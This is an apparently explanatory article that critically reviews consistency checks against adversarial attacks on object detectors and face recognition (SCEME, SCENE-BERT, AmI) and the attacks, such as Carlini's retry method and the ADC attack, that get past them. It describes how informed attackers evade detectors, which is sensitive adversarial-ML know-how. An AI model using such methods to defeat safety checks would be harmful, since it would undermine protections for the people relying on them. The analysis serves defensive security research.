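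One GRU handles the message from the other regions and another handles the message from the whole scene, which makes four gate vectors for each region. Li and colleagues put these together with the original appearance features to form the region's context profile:

x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂]

The profile describes a region's appearance and how the region responded to its neighbours, in numbers that a person couldn't interpret. It doesn't list the neighbouring objects.

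Li and colleagues first trained the graph network to detect objects, keeping Faster R-CNN fixed and randomly deleting some appearance features so that the network had to rely more on context. They then ran it on the training images, sorted the profiles by predicted class, and trained an auto-encoder for each class. An auto-encoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and is trained to rebuild it. One trained only on car profiles should rebuild a typical car profile well and other profiles badly.

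The alarm score is the difference between a profile and its reconstruction. If Faster R-CNN labels a stop sign "car", SCEME passes the region's profile to the car auto-encoder, which should produce a large error. Background has its own auto-encoder. When an attack hides a person, Faster R-CNN usually still proposes a region there but labels it background, and the background auto-encoder should reconstruct that region's profile badly. Fewer than 1% of hiding attacks left no region to check.

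UnMask gets its evidence from a separate network that finds parts, but SCEME takes r from Faster R-CNN itself, and r is what the attack disturbs. A high score could mean that an object doesn't belong in the scene, or just that the attack has left unusual numbers in the detector's features.

### What SCEME detected

Li and colleagues attacked one object or one patch of background at a time. For the digital attacks, they used the iterative fast gradient sign method, which is closely related to PGD, and changed only pixels inside the box around the target. The physical attacks used the simulated stickers. The table gives the ROC-AUC for SCEME and for a reduced version whose auto-encoders received only the appearance features, r.

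| Attack | VOC, appearance only | VOC, SCEME | COCO, appearance only | COCO, SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital miscategorisation | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Digital hiding | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Digital appearing | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Physical miscategorisation | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Physical hiding | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Physical appearing | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

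These scores are high and did not depend much on how the attacker computed the perturbation. Against a simpler, single-step attack, the ROC-AUC for digital miscategorisation was 0.947 on VOC and 0.915 on COCO.

Digital appearing attacks were the hardest to detect, especially when the false object was on empty background. On VOC, the ROC-AUC was 0.748 when the false object did not overlap a real one and 0.924 when the overlap was between 40% and 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A false object on top of a real one leaves several regions in the same place with conflicting labels, which does not happen when the false object is on an empty road. A false object on an empty road could also make a car brake unnecessarily.

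Many of COCO's 80 classes had too few examples to train an auto-encoder, so Li and colleagues trained auto-encoders only for background and 11 classes: person, car, chair, dining table, bowl, cat, cow, elephant, giraffe, zebra and stop sign. They tested only miscategorisations into those classes. Several of these classes, such as giraffe and zebra, have very distinctive surroundings, so they are probably easier than average for a context check.

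This also affects the stop sign study, which used 1,000 attacked stop signs from COCO. Here is how many of them each method detected at five false positive rates.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| Appearance only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| Feature squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

COCO has no class for speed limit signs, so the stop signs in this test were presumably misclassified as cars, people or other things on the list above. A "giraffe" at a road junction is much easier to reject than a speed limit sign. The study shows that SCEME can detect attacks on stop signs, but it doesn't test the change from stop sign to speed limit sign that motivated the system.

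The false positive rates are also per region, and Yin and colleagues note that SCEME processes hundreds of regions in each image. Even a rate of 0.1% could therefore flag a fair share of clean images, and a rate of 10% would be unusable. The 54% column is the most relevant, but attacks are rare enough that even its false alarms could far outnumber the real ones.

Feature squeezing, the baseline in the last row, compares a model's prediction on an image with its prediction on a smoothed copy that has fewer colours. It did worse here than flagging regions at random, which would catch 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Li and colleagues had to adapt it for object detection, using a separate classifier trained on cropped objects. The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, so they may often have failed to fool that classifier, leaving no change in prediction to detect. SCEME's lead of more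 than 20% over feature squeezing is therefore weak evidence that context helps.

### How much of the result comes from context

The appearance-only version is a better comparison. For digital miscategorisation, its ROC-AUC was 0.866 on VOC and 0.901 on COCO. Chance is 0.5, so appearance features alone account for about 84% of SCEME's improvement over chance on VOC and 87% on COCO. For hiding attacks, adding the gate vectors raised the ROC-AUC by 0.005 to 0.014.

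The gate vectors made more difference when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full system detected 54% of the attacked stop signs, while the appearance-only version detected 33%. At a 10% rate, the gap was only two percentage points. Anyone deploying a check would care about the 0.1% setting, so the gate vectors are worth having.

It's harder to say whether the gain comes from context. Li and colleagues note that appearance features already contain some context, because the deeper layers of Faster R-CNN use most of the image to compute a region's features. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) demonstrates this by pasting an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moving it around. In some positions the detector missed the elephant or labeled it a chair, and it relabeled or stopped detecting other objects that did not overlap the elephant. The appearance-only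 version therefore also uses some context, so the comparison may understate how much context contributes.

The gates also carry information about the region itself, because SCEME computes them from both the message v and the region's own features r, as the equations above show. Adding them to the profile therefore gives the auto-encoder more information about the neighbours, but also a second source of information about the region's appearance. Even testing a profile with the gates but without r would not fully separate these two kinds of information.

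Results by number of objects suggest that neighbouring objects are not the main evidence. These are SCEME's scores for digital miscategorisation.

| Objects in the image | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.952 |
| 6 | 0.912 | 0.965 |

SCEME gives its best results on images with one object, which suggests that it doesn't depend mostly on what else is in the picture. Li and colleagues explain that objects get smaller as a scene fills up, which leaves fewer regions on each, and that relationships between objects only make up for this when there are many of them. This fits their results on VOC, where the score rose from 0.830 for objects with one to three regions to 0.950 for those with nine to twelve. But they counted an attack as detected if SCEME flagged any region on the object, so more regions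 also meant more chances to raise an alarm. Larger objects may also be easier to check.

Li and colleagues also tested a plain co-occurrence model, which is closer to the toy example. It connects the suspect region to the other regions among the detector's 20 most confident, and compares how their labels relate in this image with how often they appeared together in training. Its ROC-AUC was 0.675 on VOC and 0.605 on COCO for digital miscategorisation, and 0.810 and 0.546 for physical miscategorisation. It could not handle hiding or appearing attacks because they involve background, and the researchers had no way to count how often background co-occurs with anything. It did worse on COCO even though COCO images have more objects, which should make co-occurrence more informative.

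In two examples, SCEME missed an attack that SCENE-BERT caught. One attack caused a peacock to be labeled a boat, and the other caused a horse to be labeled a dining table. Both labels were clearly out of place in their scenes. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders may have relied more on visual features than on context, which is also the most natural explanation for the numbers above.

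### Turning a scene into a sentence

SCENE-BERT removes appearance from the check. It receives only the object detector's output and turns it into a sentence in an artificial language, SCENE-Lang. The image is a 3 × 3 grid, and each word combines an object's class with the grid cell that contains its centre. VOC's 20 classes give 180 possible words, and COCO's 80 give 720. With the cells numbered from left to right and top to bottom, the street in the toy example might become:

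2-traffic-light, 5-truck, 7-person

The words appear in order of cell number. Yin and colleagues then trained a BERT-type language model on sentences made from the datasets' correct labels. BERT models learn by predicting missing words from the words on either side, which is nearly the same task as predicting an object from the rest of a scene.

To check an image, SCENE-BERT masks one word at a time and predicts it from the others. The score for an object is the model's confidence in the word that the detector reported, or zero if that word is not among the model's predictions. The image gets the lowest score of any object in it:

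c = minimum over i of f(T, M, tᵢ)

Here T is the sentence, M marks the masked word, and f is the model's confidence in the reported word tᵢ. The detector flags an attack when c is low. If an attack turned "5-truck" into "5-sofa", the model would predict the masked word from a traffic light and a person. It might give some confidence to "5-car" and "5-truck" but none to "5-sofa", so c would be zero.

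The grid cells help. When Yin and colleagues compared only the classes and ignored the cells, ROC-AUC fell for all three kinds of attack.

SCENE-BERT needs only labels and boxes, so it works with almost any object detector. SCEME works only with detectors built like Faster R-CNN and needs retraining whenever the detector changes. Yin and colleagues tested SCENE-BERT on Faster R-CNN and on YOLO, a faster, one-stage detector. Their attacks could alter the whole image, with an L∞ budget of 10. They scored whole images instead of regions, using SCEME's highest regional error as its score for the image.

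| Dataset and object detector | Check | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The paper reports that SCENE-BERT's ROC-AUC is above 0.72 in most cases and only 5% worse than SCEME's. The 5% figure matches the result for miscategorisation attacks, but SCENE-BERT was one point better on appearing attacks and 21 points worse on hiding attacks. The comparison covers only VOC because SCEME's auto-encoders could not learn COCO's rare classes.

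For miscategorisation and appearing attacks, though, SCENE-BERT did nearly as well with a handful of labels and grid cells as SCEME did with its full profile of features. It also did far better than the plain co-occurrence model, which uses much the same information. This suggests that the co-occurrence model's poor scores were partly due to the model itself. The tests are not directly comparable, however, because Yin and colleagues left out every image with only one object, where SCENE-BERT would have nothing to predict from. On a dataset like VOC, that makes the test a lot easier.

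SCENE-BERT is clearly weakest against hiding attacks. Its score of 0.55 on COCO is close to guessing, and feature squeezing did better with both detectors (0.74 for Faster R-CNN and 0.60 for YOLO). If an attack removes one person from a crowd, the sentence still describes a crowd. Unlike the toy rule, SCENE-BERT can catch some hidden objects, because a missing word can make the remaining words harder to predict. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch, which should be on a person or a table and looks suspicious if the detector reports neither, but most objects don't depend on one neighbour in this way.

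SCEME's high scores on hiding attacks fit this explanation. Its appearance-only version already reached 0.976, presumably because a region that contains a person doesn't have the features of empty background. SCENE-BERT doesn't receive those features.

The miscategorisations that SCENE-BERT missed were plausible swaps, like the car and the truck in the toy example. One attack relabelled a bus as a car. Another relabelled a person beside somebody else as a horse, which produced the ordinary combination of a person and a horse. A third relabelled a keyboard beside a laptop as a second laptop.

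Yin and colleagues argue that attacks matter less when the false label still fits the scene. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for another car is unlikely to drive into it, and they think the same may be true of one that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign. They also expect these attacks to take more effort.

The bus example is reasonable, but the argument doesn't extend to attacks that hide objects. If a detector misses one pedestrian among several, its remaining predictions still fit the scene, so the attacker needs no special care, and the miss could kill someone. The unaware attackers in these experiments hid objects without trying to respect context, and SCENE-BERT barely detected those attacks on COCO.

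### Genuine scenes that look wrong

The boat and the cow in the toy example come from a real false alarm. Yin and colleagues found a clean photograph with a person lying on a cow and a boat in the same scene. SCENE-BERT flagged the image because boats and cows had rarely or never appeared together in its training data. They acknowledge that the boat was out of context, though not because of an attack. They propose using more training data, perhaps including ordinary text. That would help with boats and cows, but the training data will always lack some combinations.

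An attack on one object can also cause a false alarm on a nearby object. When an attack mislabelled a horse, SCEME also flagged the unaltered person next to it, because the horse was part of the person's context. Li and colleagues say this was rare. Such a false alarm does less harm than one on a clean image, because the image does contain an attack, but it could mislead a system that tried to repair only the flagged object.

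In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a consistency check to find out-of-place objects when there is no attacker. Their system predicts each object's class twice, once from the object alone and once with the help of its neighbours, and measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge. To test it, they made about 106,000 images from COCO photographs by pasting animals and vehicles into rooms, putting appliances and food outdoors, or enlarging objects to between two and five times their original size.

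The ROC-AUC was 0.986 for objects in the wrong setting and 0.921 for objects of the wrong size. These are good results for finding odd objects, but an attack detector that responded in the same way would raise a false alarm for nearly every such object. The experiment can't show how often that would happen on a real road, because the researchers made the strange scenes themselves.

It does show how much a context check depends on the object detector. The overall score was 0.980 with the correct boxes and labels for every object, but fell to 0.897 with correct boxes and predicted labels, and to 0.771 with boxes from a real detector. Acharya and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong boxes and wrong labels. The toy example assumed that every label was right except the one under attack, which no real detector can guarantee.

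More detailed scene models may narrow down what counts as strange. Yin and colleagues used only co-occurrence because, in 2021, software that described relationships such as "man riding a horse" made too many mistakes on clean images. *BUSSARD* (Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn, 2026) does model relationships, by estimating how likely each combination of object, relation and object is in offices and dining rooms. Such a model could distinguish a person lying on a cow from a person standing beside one. But BUSSARD is designed to find unusual arrangements, so it should still flag an unusual scene in an image no one has altered.

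Another option is to compare two networks that analyse the same image for different purposes. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object, and measure how many objects the two agree on. An unusual combination, such as a boat beside a cow, doesn't matter if both networks recognise the objects, and the networks can still be compared when the image contains only one object. On 1,000 driving images, the best pairs of networks reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999 against attacks aimed at only one network in the pair, and all 30 pairs scored above 0.85.

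## Face attributes: a detector, its refutation and a disputed replication

Researchers tested UnMask and the two scene checks against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. A defence that does well in such tests can fail once attackers do try. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. AmI, a consistency check for face recognition, is a useful case because its developers, a critic and a team of replicators have published conflicting results.

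### Ten detectors meet an attacker who tries

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study became the model for this kind of test. They collected ten detectors from seven papers. Most of the detectors relied on a property that was supposed to separate attacked images from natural ones.

They began with an attacker who didn't know about the detector, but used a stronger attack than many of the developers had. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than people had believed. One that examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier had caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, while flagging 28% of clean images.

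Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks for informed attackers. Their basic attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the size of the change, ℓ falls as the classifier comes to prefer the attacker's label, and c sets the balance between the two. For a detector that measures how typical an image is of its predicted class, they added another loss, ℓ₂, which reaches zero once the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images:

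‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

All ten detectors failed against attackers who knew their parameters. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST.

At least one detector relied on a property that turned out to depend on the dataset. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training set to those that vary least. Attacked MNIST digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank borders around the digits. Border pixels are nearly always zero in natural MNIST images, so the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, and a typical attack changes those pixels. An attacker could presumably leave the border alone. The difference between attacked and natural images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose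 photographs have no blank border.

The typicality detector did even worse on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the attacked image looked more typical than the original.

The most successful of the ten detectors is also the closest to a consistency check. It runs an image through many copies of the classifier, each with a different random set of neurons switched off, and flags the image if their predictions vary too much. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it, and still caught 60% of the altered images in the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that this attack's loss was badly scaled for optimisation, so they replaced it with one that rewarded fooling many of the random copies at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

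This is a good reason to be suspicious of any defence that has survived only one informed attack. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at 60%, the detector would have looked fairly robust. It did force attackers to make changes about five times larger on average on CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break.

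Detectors that used an extra neural network to recognise attacks were the least effective. This result doesn't directly apply to semantic checks, because they mostly use their extra networks to describe the image.

### How AmI finds the neurons for a nose

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built AmI to protect VGG-Face, a widely used network that identifies people from photographs. In one example, an attacker alters a picture of the actress Isla Fisher so that VGG-Face identifies her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth look the same as before, so the new label can't depend on them and the network must be responding to something people don't perceive.

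UnMask would look for the face's parts with a separate network. AmI looks inside VGG-Face for neurons that respond to four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. Tao and colleagues call these neurons attribute witnesses. To find the witnesses for a nose, AmI does the following:

- It replaces the nose in a photograph with noses from other people, and keeps the neurons whose values change by more than the median for their layer.
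- It pastes the original nose into photographs of other people, and keeps the neurons whose values change by no more than the median.
- It takes the neurons that passed both tests.

A neuron that responds to the overall shape of a face might pass the nose-replacement test by accident, but its value should change when the same nose appears on a different face. AmI needs only ten photographs for this process. It found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute in each layer, though layers have 64 to 4,096 neurons.

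The witnesses seem to carry information about the attributes. Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' values whether an attribute was present in an image. It was right at least 93% of the time on photographs from the VGG Face dataset, and between 84% and 98% on a dataset of different people.

AmI then makes an altered copy of VGG-Face, without any retraining, in which the witnesses have more influence and the other neurons have less. If a non-witness neuron has a value v above the average for witnesses in its layer, AmI reduces it to

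v · e^(−(v − μ)/(100σ))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' values. It raises each witness's value to

v · (2.15 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ)))

where min is presumably the smallest witness value in the layer, and β controls how quickly the boost grows. A smaller β gives a bigger boost. For a witness one standard deviation above the minimum, β = 60 multiplies the value by about 1.17 and β = 5 multiplies it by about 1.33. AmI makes these adjustments layer by layer, so small differences can add up.

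Finally, both networks identify the person in the photograph, and AmI raises an alarm if they give different names. In the common form of these checks, M is VGG-Face, E is its altered copy, and d is 0 or 1. There is no threshold to adjust, so reducing false alarms requires changing the altered network, for example through β.

The weakening step also includes an operation that has little to do with faces. AmI trims the edges from the grids of values that non-witness neurons produce, then stretches them back to full size (in one layer, from 28 × 28 to 24 × 24 and back). This could matter a good deal, because resizing alone might disrupt a finely tuned perturbation and the weakening formula is mild. The formula halves a neuron's value only when it is about 69 standard deviations above the witnesses' mean, though the standard deviation could be small in layers with few witnesses. The published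 tests combine trimming with weakening, so they don't show how much of AmI's success comes from face attributes.

### The published results

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 attacked images for each. Some changed pixels all over the photograph, while others added a visible patch or a pair of patterned glasses. AmI detected 94% of the attacked images on average. It did worst on the glasses, at 85%, and detected between 91% and 100% of the images from three attacks that Carlini and Wagner had designed. Feature squeezing detected 55% on average.

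AmI's false positive rate was 9.91% on the VGG Face dataset and 8.97% on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity portraits. Feature squeezing's rates were much higher, at 23.32% and 28.43%, but AmI would still wrongly flag about one in ten unaltered photographs.

The balance between the two error rates was delicate. When Tao and colleagues strengthened the witnesses without weakening the other neurons, false positives fell to 2.33%, but detection of the patch attacks fell to between 8% and 19%. In another test they left out the witnesses for one attribute at a time. Detection hardly changed, which they took as a sign of robustness, but false positives rose to about 18% without either eye, 21% without the mouth and 27% without the nose. Because false positives roughly doubled, the system did not cope well with the loss of one attribute.

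All the attacks targeted VGG-Face, and none tried to fool the altered copy. NeurIPS (2018), a leading machine learning conference, published three reviews with the paper. The reviewers asked about beards, other recognition tasks and loose use of the word "causality", but none asked for a test against an attacker who knew about AmI. One said they weren't an expert on adversarial methods. The conference selected the paper for a spotlight presentation, given to about the top 3% of submissions.

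### Carlini's refutation

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No." The AmI paper did not specify how large a change an attacker could make, so Carlini asked AmI's developers. They gave him an L∞ limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 intensity levels out of 255, which was at most a third of the usual limit.

His test was deliberately simple. He chose a wrong identity at random and, without using AmI, altered the photograph until the original VGG-Face was highly confident in that identity. Then he checked whether AmI's altered network made the same mistake. If it didn't, he started again. He eventually succeeded with every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the resulting images, though it wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones.

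Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, which is true of how he made each image. But he kept only the images that AmI passed, so an attacker would have to know about the check or at least see which images it rejected. Keeping only those images also guarantees the 0% detection rate. The informative result is that he always succeeded, usually within a few dozen attempts.

Carlini's result is compatible with the original detection rates, because Tao and colleagues measured how often AmI catches a single attempt, while Carlini measured whether it stops an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% got through. AmI would then have caught about 97% of attempts, in line with what Tao and colleagues reported for similar attacks.

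For a security system, the second measurement is usually the one that matters. A door that locked people out after three rejected photographs would stop roughly nine out of ten of these attackers if they had to practise on the door itself. But AmI's developers had published its code, which Carlini ran, and an attacker can practise on a copy without being locked out. Carlini expected an attack designed to fool both networks to be much more efficient and just as successful, but he did not run one, partly because AmI uses an older software framework that he preferred to avoid.

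Carlini counted any wrong identity as a success, which is enough for somebody who wants to avoid recognition. An impostor trying to unlock a particular person's phone has to be recognized as that person, and he also didn't measure how often AmI would miss such targeted attacks.

### The replication and the parameter β

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), who were not part of the original team, tried to reproduce both sets of results in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They found that AmI's performance depends heavily on its settings, and that with a different setting it could still detect Carlini's attack. Ma and Ye (2025) give detailed figures for four of the seven original attacks in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

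They used the original code and data. With β = 60, the value in the original paper, they got much lower detection rates. They could match the published rates only by choosing β separately for different attacks.

| Attack | Published rate | Replication, β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity on the list as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, identity after the correct one as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
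| Glasses, first identity on the list as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, identity after the correct one as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Single-step gradient attack | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Multi-step gradient attack | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye infer that the high published rates came from tuning β. That is possible, but matching those rates by adjusting β is weaker evidence than it seems. Each rate comes from about 100 images and β can take any value, so if detection rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will probably reproduce almost any rate. According to the original paper, the detector's developers chose β using 100 clean photographs, which would have given one value for all attacks. Differences in the computing environment might also explain the gap between the published and replicated rates. Ma and Ye found different results on Windows, Mac and Linux, and with different software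 frameworks, although they had only three or four attacked images for each combination.

Whatever the explanation, the tuned rates are not a fair guide to how AmI would perform in use. A camera at a door doesn't know whether the next visitor will wear patterned glasses or carry a photograph with a subtle perturbation, so it can't switch from β = 8 to β = 19 at the right moment. The useful experiment would fix one value of β, then measure detection for every attack and false alarms on clean photographs. Ma and Ye do not report false positive rates on clean photographs for any of the tuned settings. (They criticise the original evaluation for overlooking false positives, but Tao and colleagues did measure them, on two datasets.)

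### What happened at β = 5

The reply to Carlini has the same problem, more severely. Carlini had not released his altered photographs, so Ma and Ye used his code to generate 6,705. At β = 60, three of these fooled both networks in the same way and passed the check. At β = 5, AmI flagged all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's conditions.

Here are their results for the whole set, where "right" and "wrong" refer to the protected model, VGG-Face.

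| Outcome | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face right, no alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| VGG-Face right, alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| VGG-Face wrong, alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| VGG-Face wrong, no alarm | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI flagged 93% of all the images and 92% of the 5,385 that VGG-Face identified correctly. It caught the three images that had passed at β = 60, but so would a check that flagged every image. The altered network correctly named only 437 of the 6,705 images, so it seems to have become too inaccurate to be a useful check on VGG-Face's predictions.

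The 92% was measured on failed attacks, so it is not a false positive rate in the usual sense. Perturbations too weak to fool VGG-Face may still have disturbed the altered copy. However, Ma and Ye count such cases as false positives, and a setting that produces this many would have to perform very well on clean photographs before anyone could use it.

The two columns also don't cover the same images. β has no effect on VGG-Face, so the number of wrong identifications should be the same for the same images, but it rises from 13 to 1,320. If the smaller set was part of the larger one, the run at β = 60 left out 2,441 images, including almost every attack that worked. Ma and Ye don't explain the omission. AmI caught 10 of the 13 successful attacks at β = 60, but because of this problem, that result is not much use for estimating its detection rate.

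Even a setting with few false alarms would not refute Carlini's main point. The three images passed when β was 60. Changing β changes the altered network, and nobody had selected those images to fool the new one, so Ma and Ye would have had to repeat Carlini's search at the new setting to show that it resists attack. Simple retrying would probably take a long time at β = 5, since none of the 1,320 successful attacks in their table passed, but that is because the altered network disagrees with VGG-Face about nearly everything. The evidence against AmI comes from an attack that did not optimise directly against the check. Neither Carlini nor his critics have published a result for an attack that does, which would mean designing images to fool both networks.

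### Explanations can be attacked too

AmI is one of a group of detectors that examine how a network reached its prediction. Many of them use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The detectors look for attributions, or other internal signals, that would be unusual for a natural image.

Recent detection scores against standard attacks are again high. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for inputs a network processes through an unusual internal mechanism. On CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for an attack that only queries the model, and 0.880 for a single-step gradient attack. These attacks normally target only the classifier, so the scores are comparable with AmI's original results and are little evidence of how the detector would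 perform against an attacker who takes it into account.

An informed attacker would want the wrong label to come with a normal-looking explanation. *eXIAA* (2025) provides some evidence that explanations can be manipulated. Its experiments altered ImageNet photographs to change the explanations that three common attribution methods gave for two pretrained classifiers. This doesn't prove that an attacker can evade a detector, because a changed explanation can still look suspicious. But developers can't assume that the explanation will stay fixed under attack.

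Some newer work tests detectors against this kind of attacker. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector trained for one network to work on another, includes attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. AI agents may eventually make such tests routine. But in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (July 2025), Carlini and colleagues report that their best ensemble of agents broke only 37% of defences in real research code, compared with 87% of defences rewritten as exercises.

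## Scene checks tested by attackers who know about them

AmI failed against an attacker who did little more than retry. SCEME, the scene check built on an object detector's internal features, was tested more directly, with an attack called ADC that its own developers at Riverside designed to get past it. Yin and colleagues believed ADC was the first attack on object detection adapted to a consistency check.

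### One image, two aims

SCEME's context profiles and alarm scores both come from neural networks, so a small change to the pixels causes a small change in the score. An attacker who has the networks' parameters can work out which changes lower the score.

An attacker who knows about the check looks for a single image that gets both the wrong label and a low alarm score. The attacker has to achieve both within one perturbation budget, and so should expect to fool the object detector a little less often in exchange for setting off fewer alarms.

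Two features of SCEME make it harder to attack. It chooses an auto-encoder based on a region's current label, so the score can jump when the label changes. The auto-encoders are also separate from the object detector, so an attacker can't optimise directly through both. Yin and colleagues instead worked in turn on fooling the detector and passing SCEME's check, and an approximate solution was enough for the attack to work.

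### What happened to SCEME

In the main test, the informed attackers knew all the parameters of both Faster R-CNN and SCEME. They could alter the whole image within an L∞ budget of 10. Yin and colleagues set SCEME's threshold to flag 10% of clean images. They picked the false labels for miscategorisation and appearing attacks at random, so the attackers couldn't choose labels that suited the scene.

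The table compares these attackers with unaware ones. Overall success is the fooling rate multiplied by the bypass rate.

| Dataset and goal | Unaware: fooling rate | Unaware: bypass rate | Unaware: overall | Informed: fooling rate | Informed: bypass rate | Informed: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, miscategorisation | 97.02% | 19.92% | 19% | 88.63% | 90.51% | 80% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.57% | 30.14% | 30% | 98.57% | 87.20% | 86% |
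| VOC, appearing | 90.51% | 43.62% | 39% | 68.20% | 96.39% | 66% |
| COCO, miscategorisation | 93.07% | 11.89% | 11% | 86.90% | 83.67% | 73% |
| COCO, hiding | 97.27% | 11.19% | 11% | 90.82% | 75.52% | 69% |
| COCO, appearing | 78.13% | 19.35% | 15% | 66.36% | 86.08% | 57% |

At this threshold, SCEME passes 90% of clean images and flags the other 10%. On VOC, 90.51% of successful miscategorisation attacks also passed, so an alarm was no evidence of such an attack. SCEME flagged appearing attacks on VOC less often than clean images. On COCO, it flagged between 14% and 24% of successful attacks, so it could still partly distinguish them from clean images.

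A defender deciding whether to install SCEME would want to compare informed attackers who face the check with attackers who face no check. Miscategorisation attacks on VOC succeeded 97% of the time with no check and 80% of the time when informed attackers faced SCEME. Across the six rows, the check lowered the success rate by 13 to 29 percentage points. For appearing attacks on VOC, nearly all of the reduction came from attackers fooling the object detector less often.

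That is a real benefit, but it comes with a false alarm on one clean image in ten. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

### Attackers without the check's parameters

Yin and colleagues tested whether keeping parameters secret would protect SCEME. Their attackers had neither SCEME's parameters nor the object detector's, so they trained copies of both on similar photographs and designed their attacks on the copies.

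On VOC, attackers without the parameters had an overall success rate of 81% for miscategorisation and 66% for appearing attacks, almost the same as attackers with the parameters. Their success rate for hiding attacks was 74%, down from 86% with the parameters, because these attacks fooled the object detector less often. On COCO, hiding attacks succeeded as often without the parameters as with them, while success fell from 73% to 64% for miscategorisation and from 57% to 52% for appearing attacks.

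In all six cases, the bypass rate stayed within two points of its earlier value. Secrecy protected the object detector somewhat but did almost nothing to protect the check. Yin and colleagues explain that two systems trained on similar photographs learn nearly the same normal context profiles. This is plausible, since the auto-encoders are trained only to learn what is normal, and that differs little between two sets of ordinary photographs.

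However, the attackers' copy had the same design and list of classes as the real system. An attacker who guessed the design wrong would probably have a harder time.

### What made the attack harder

Some results favour the defence. When Yin and colleagues allowed changes only inside the box around the target object, the attacks' overall success fell for most goals.

| Goal | VOC, whole image | VOC, target only | COCO, whole image | COCO, target only |
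|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation | 80% | 59% | 73% | 59% |
| Hiding | 86% | 79% | 69% | 74% |
| Appearing | 66% | 33% | 57% | 39% |

Hiding attacks were affected least, and on COCO they worked slightly better than before. Yin and colleagues point out that removing an object generally doesn't violate the context, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything else.

They take the drop in the other rows as a sign that a false object needs support from elsewhere in the image. That may be right, but the bypass rates barely fell and sometimes rose. The restricted attacks failed because they changed fewer labels, not because SCEME caught more of them. Faster R-CNN draws on much of the image to label each region, so confining an attacker to one box weakens the attack whether or not a check is running. Running the unaware attack under the same restriction would separate the two explanations,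 but the published results don't include that comparison.

The restriction matters because an attacker with stickers can cover a stop sign but can't change the rest of the junction. Even so, the 59% figure is not an estimate for sticker attacks, because stickers cover a small area but can change the pixels there by far more than 10 units.

On COCO, the attacks' overall success also tended to fall as the number of objects in the scene rose. Yin and colleagues suspect that with more objects, it is harder to alter the target while keeping everything else consistent with it. The alarm rule probably contributes too, since the attacker has more regions to keep below the threshold.

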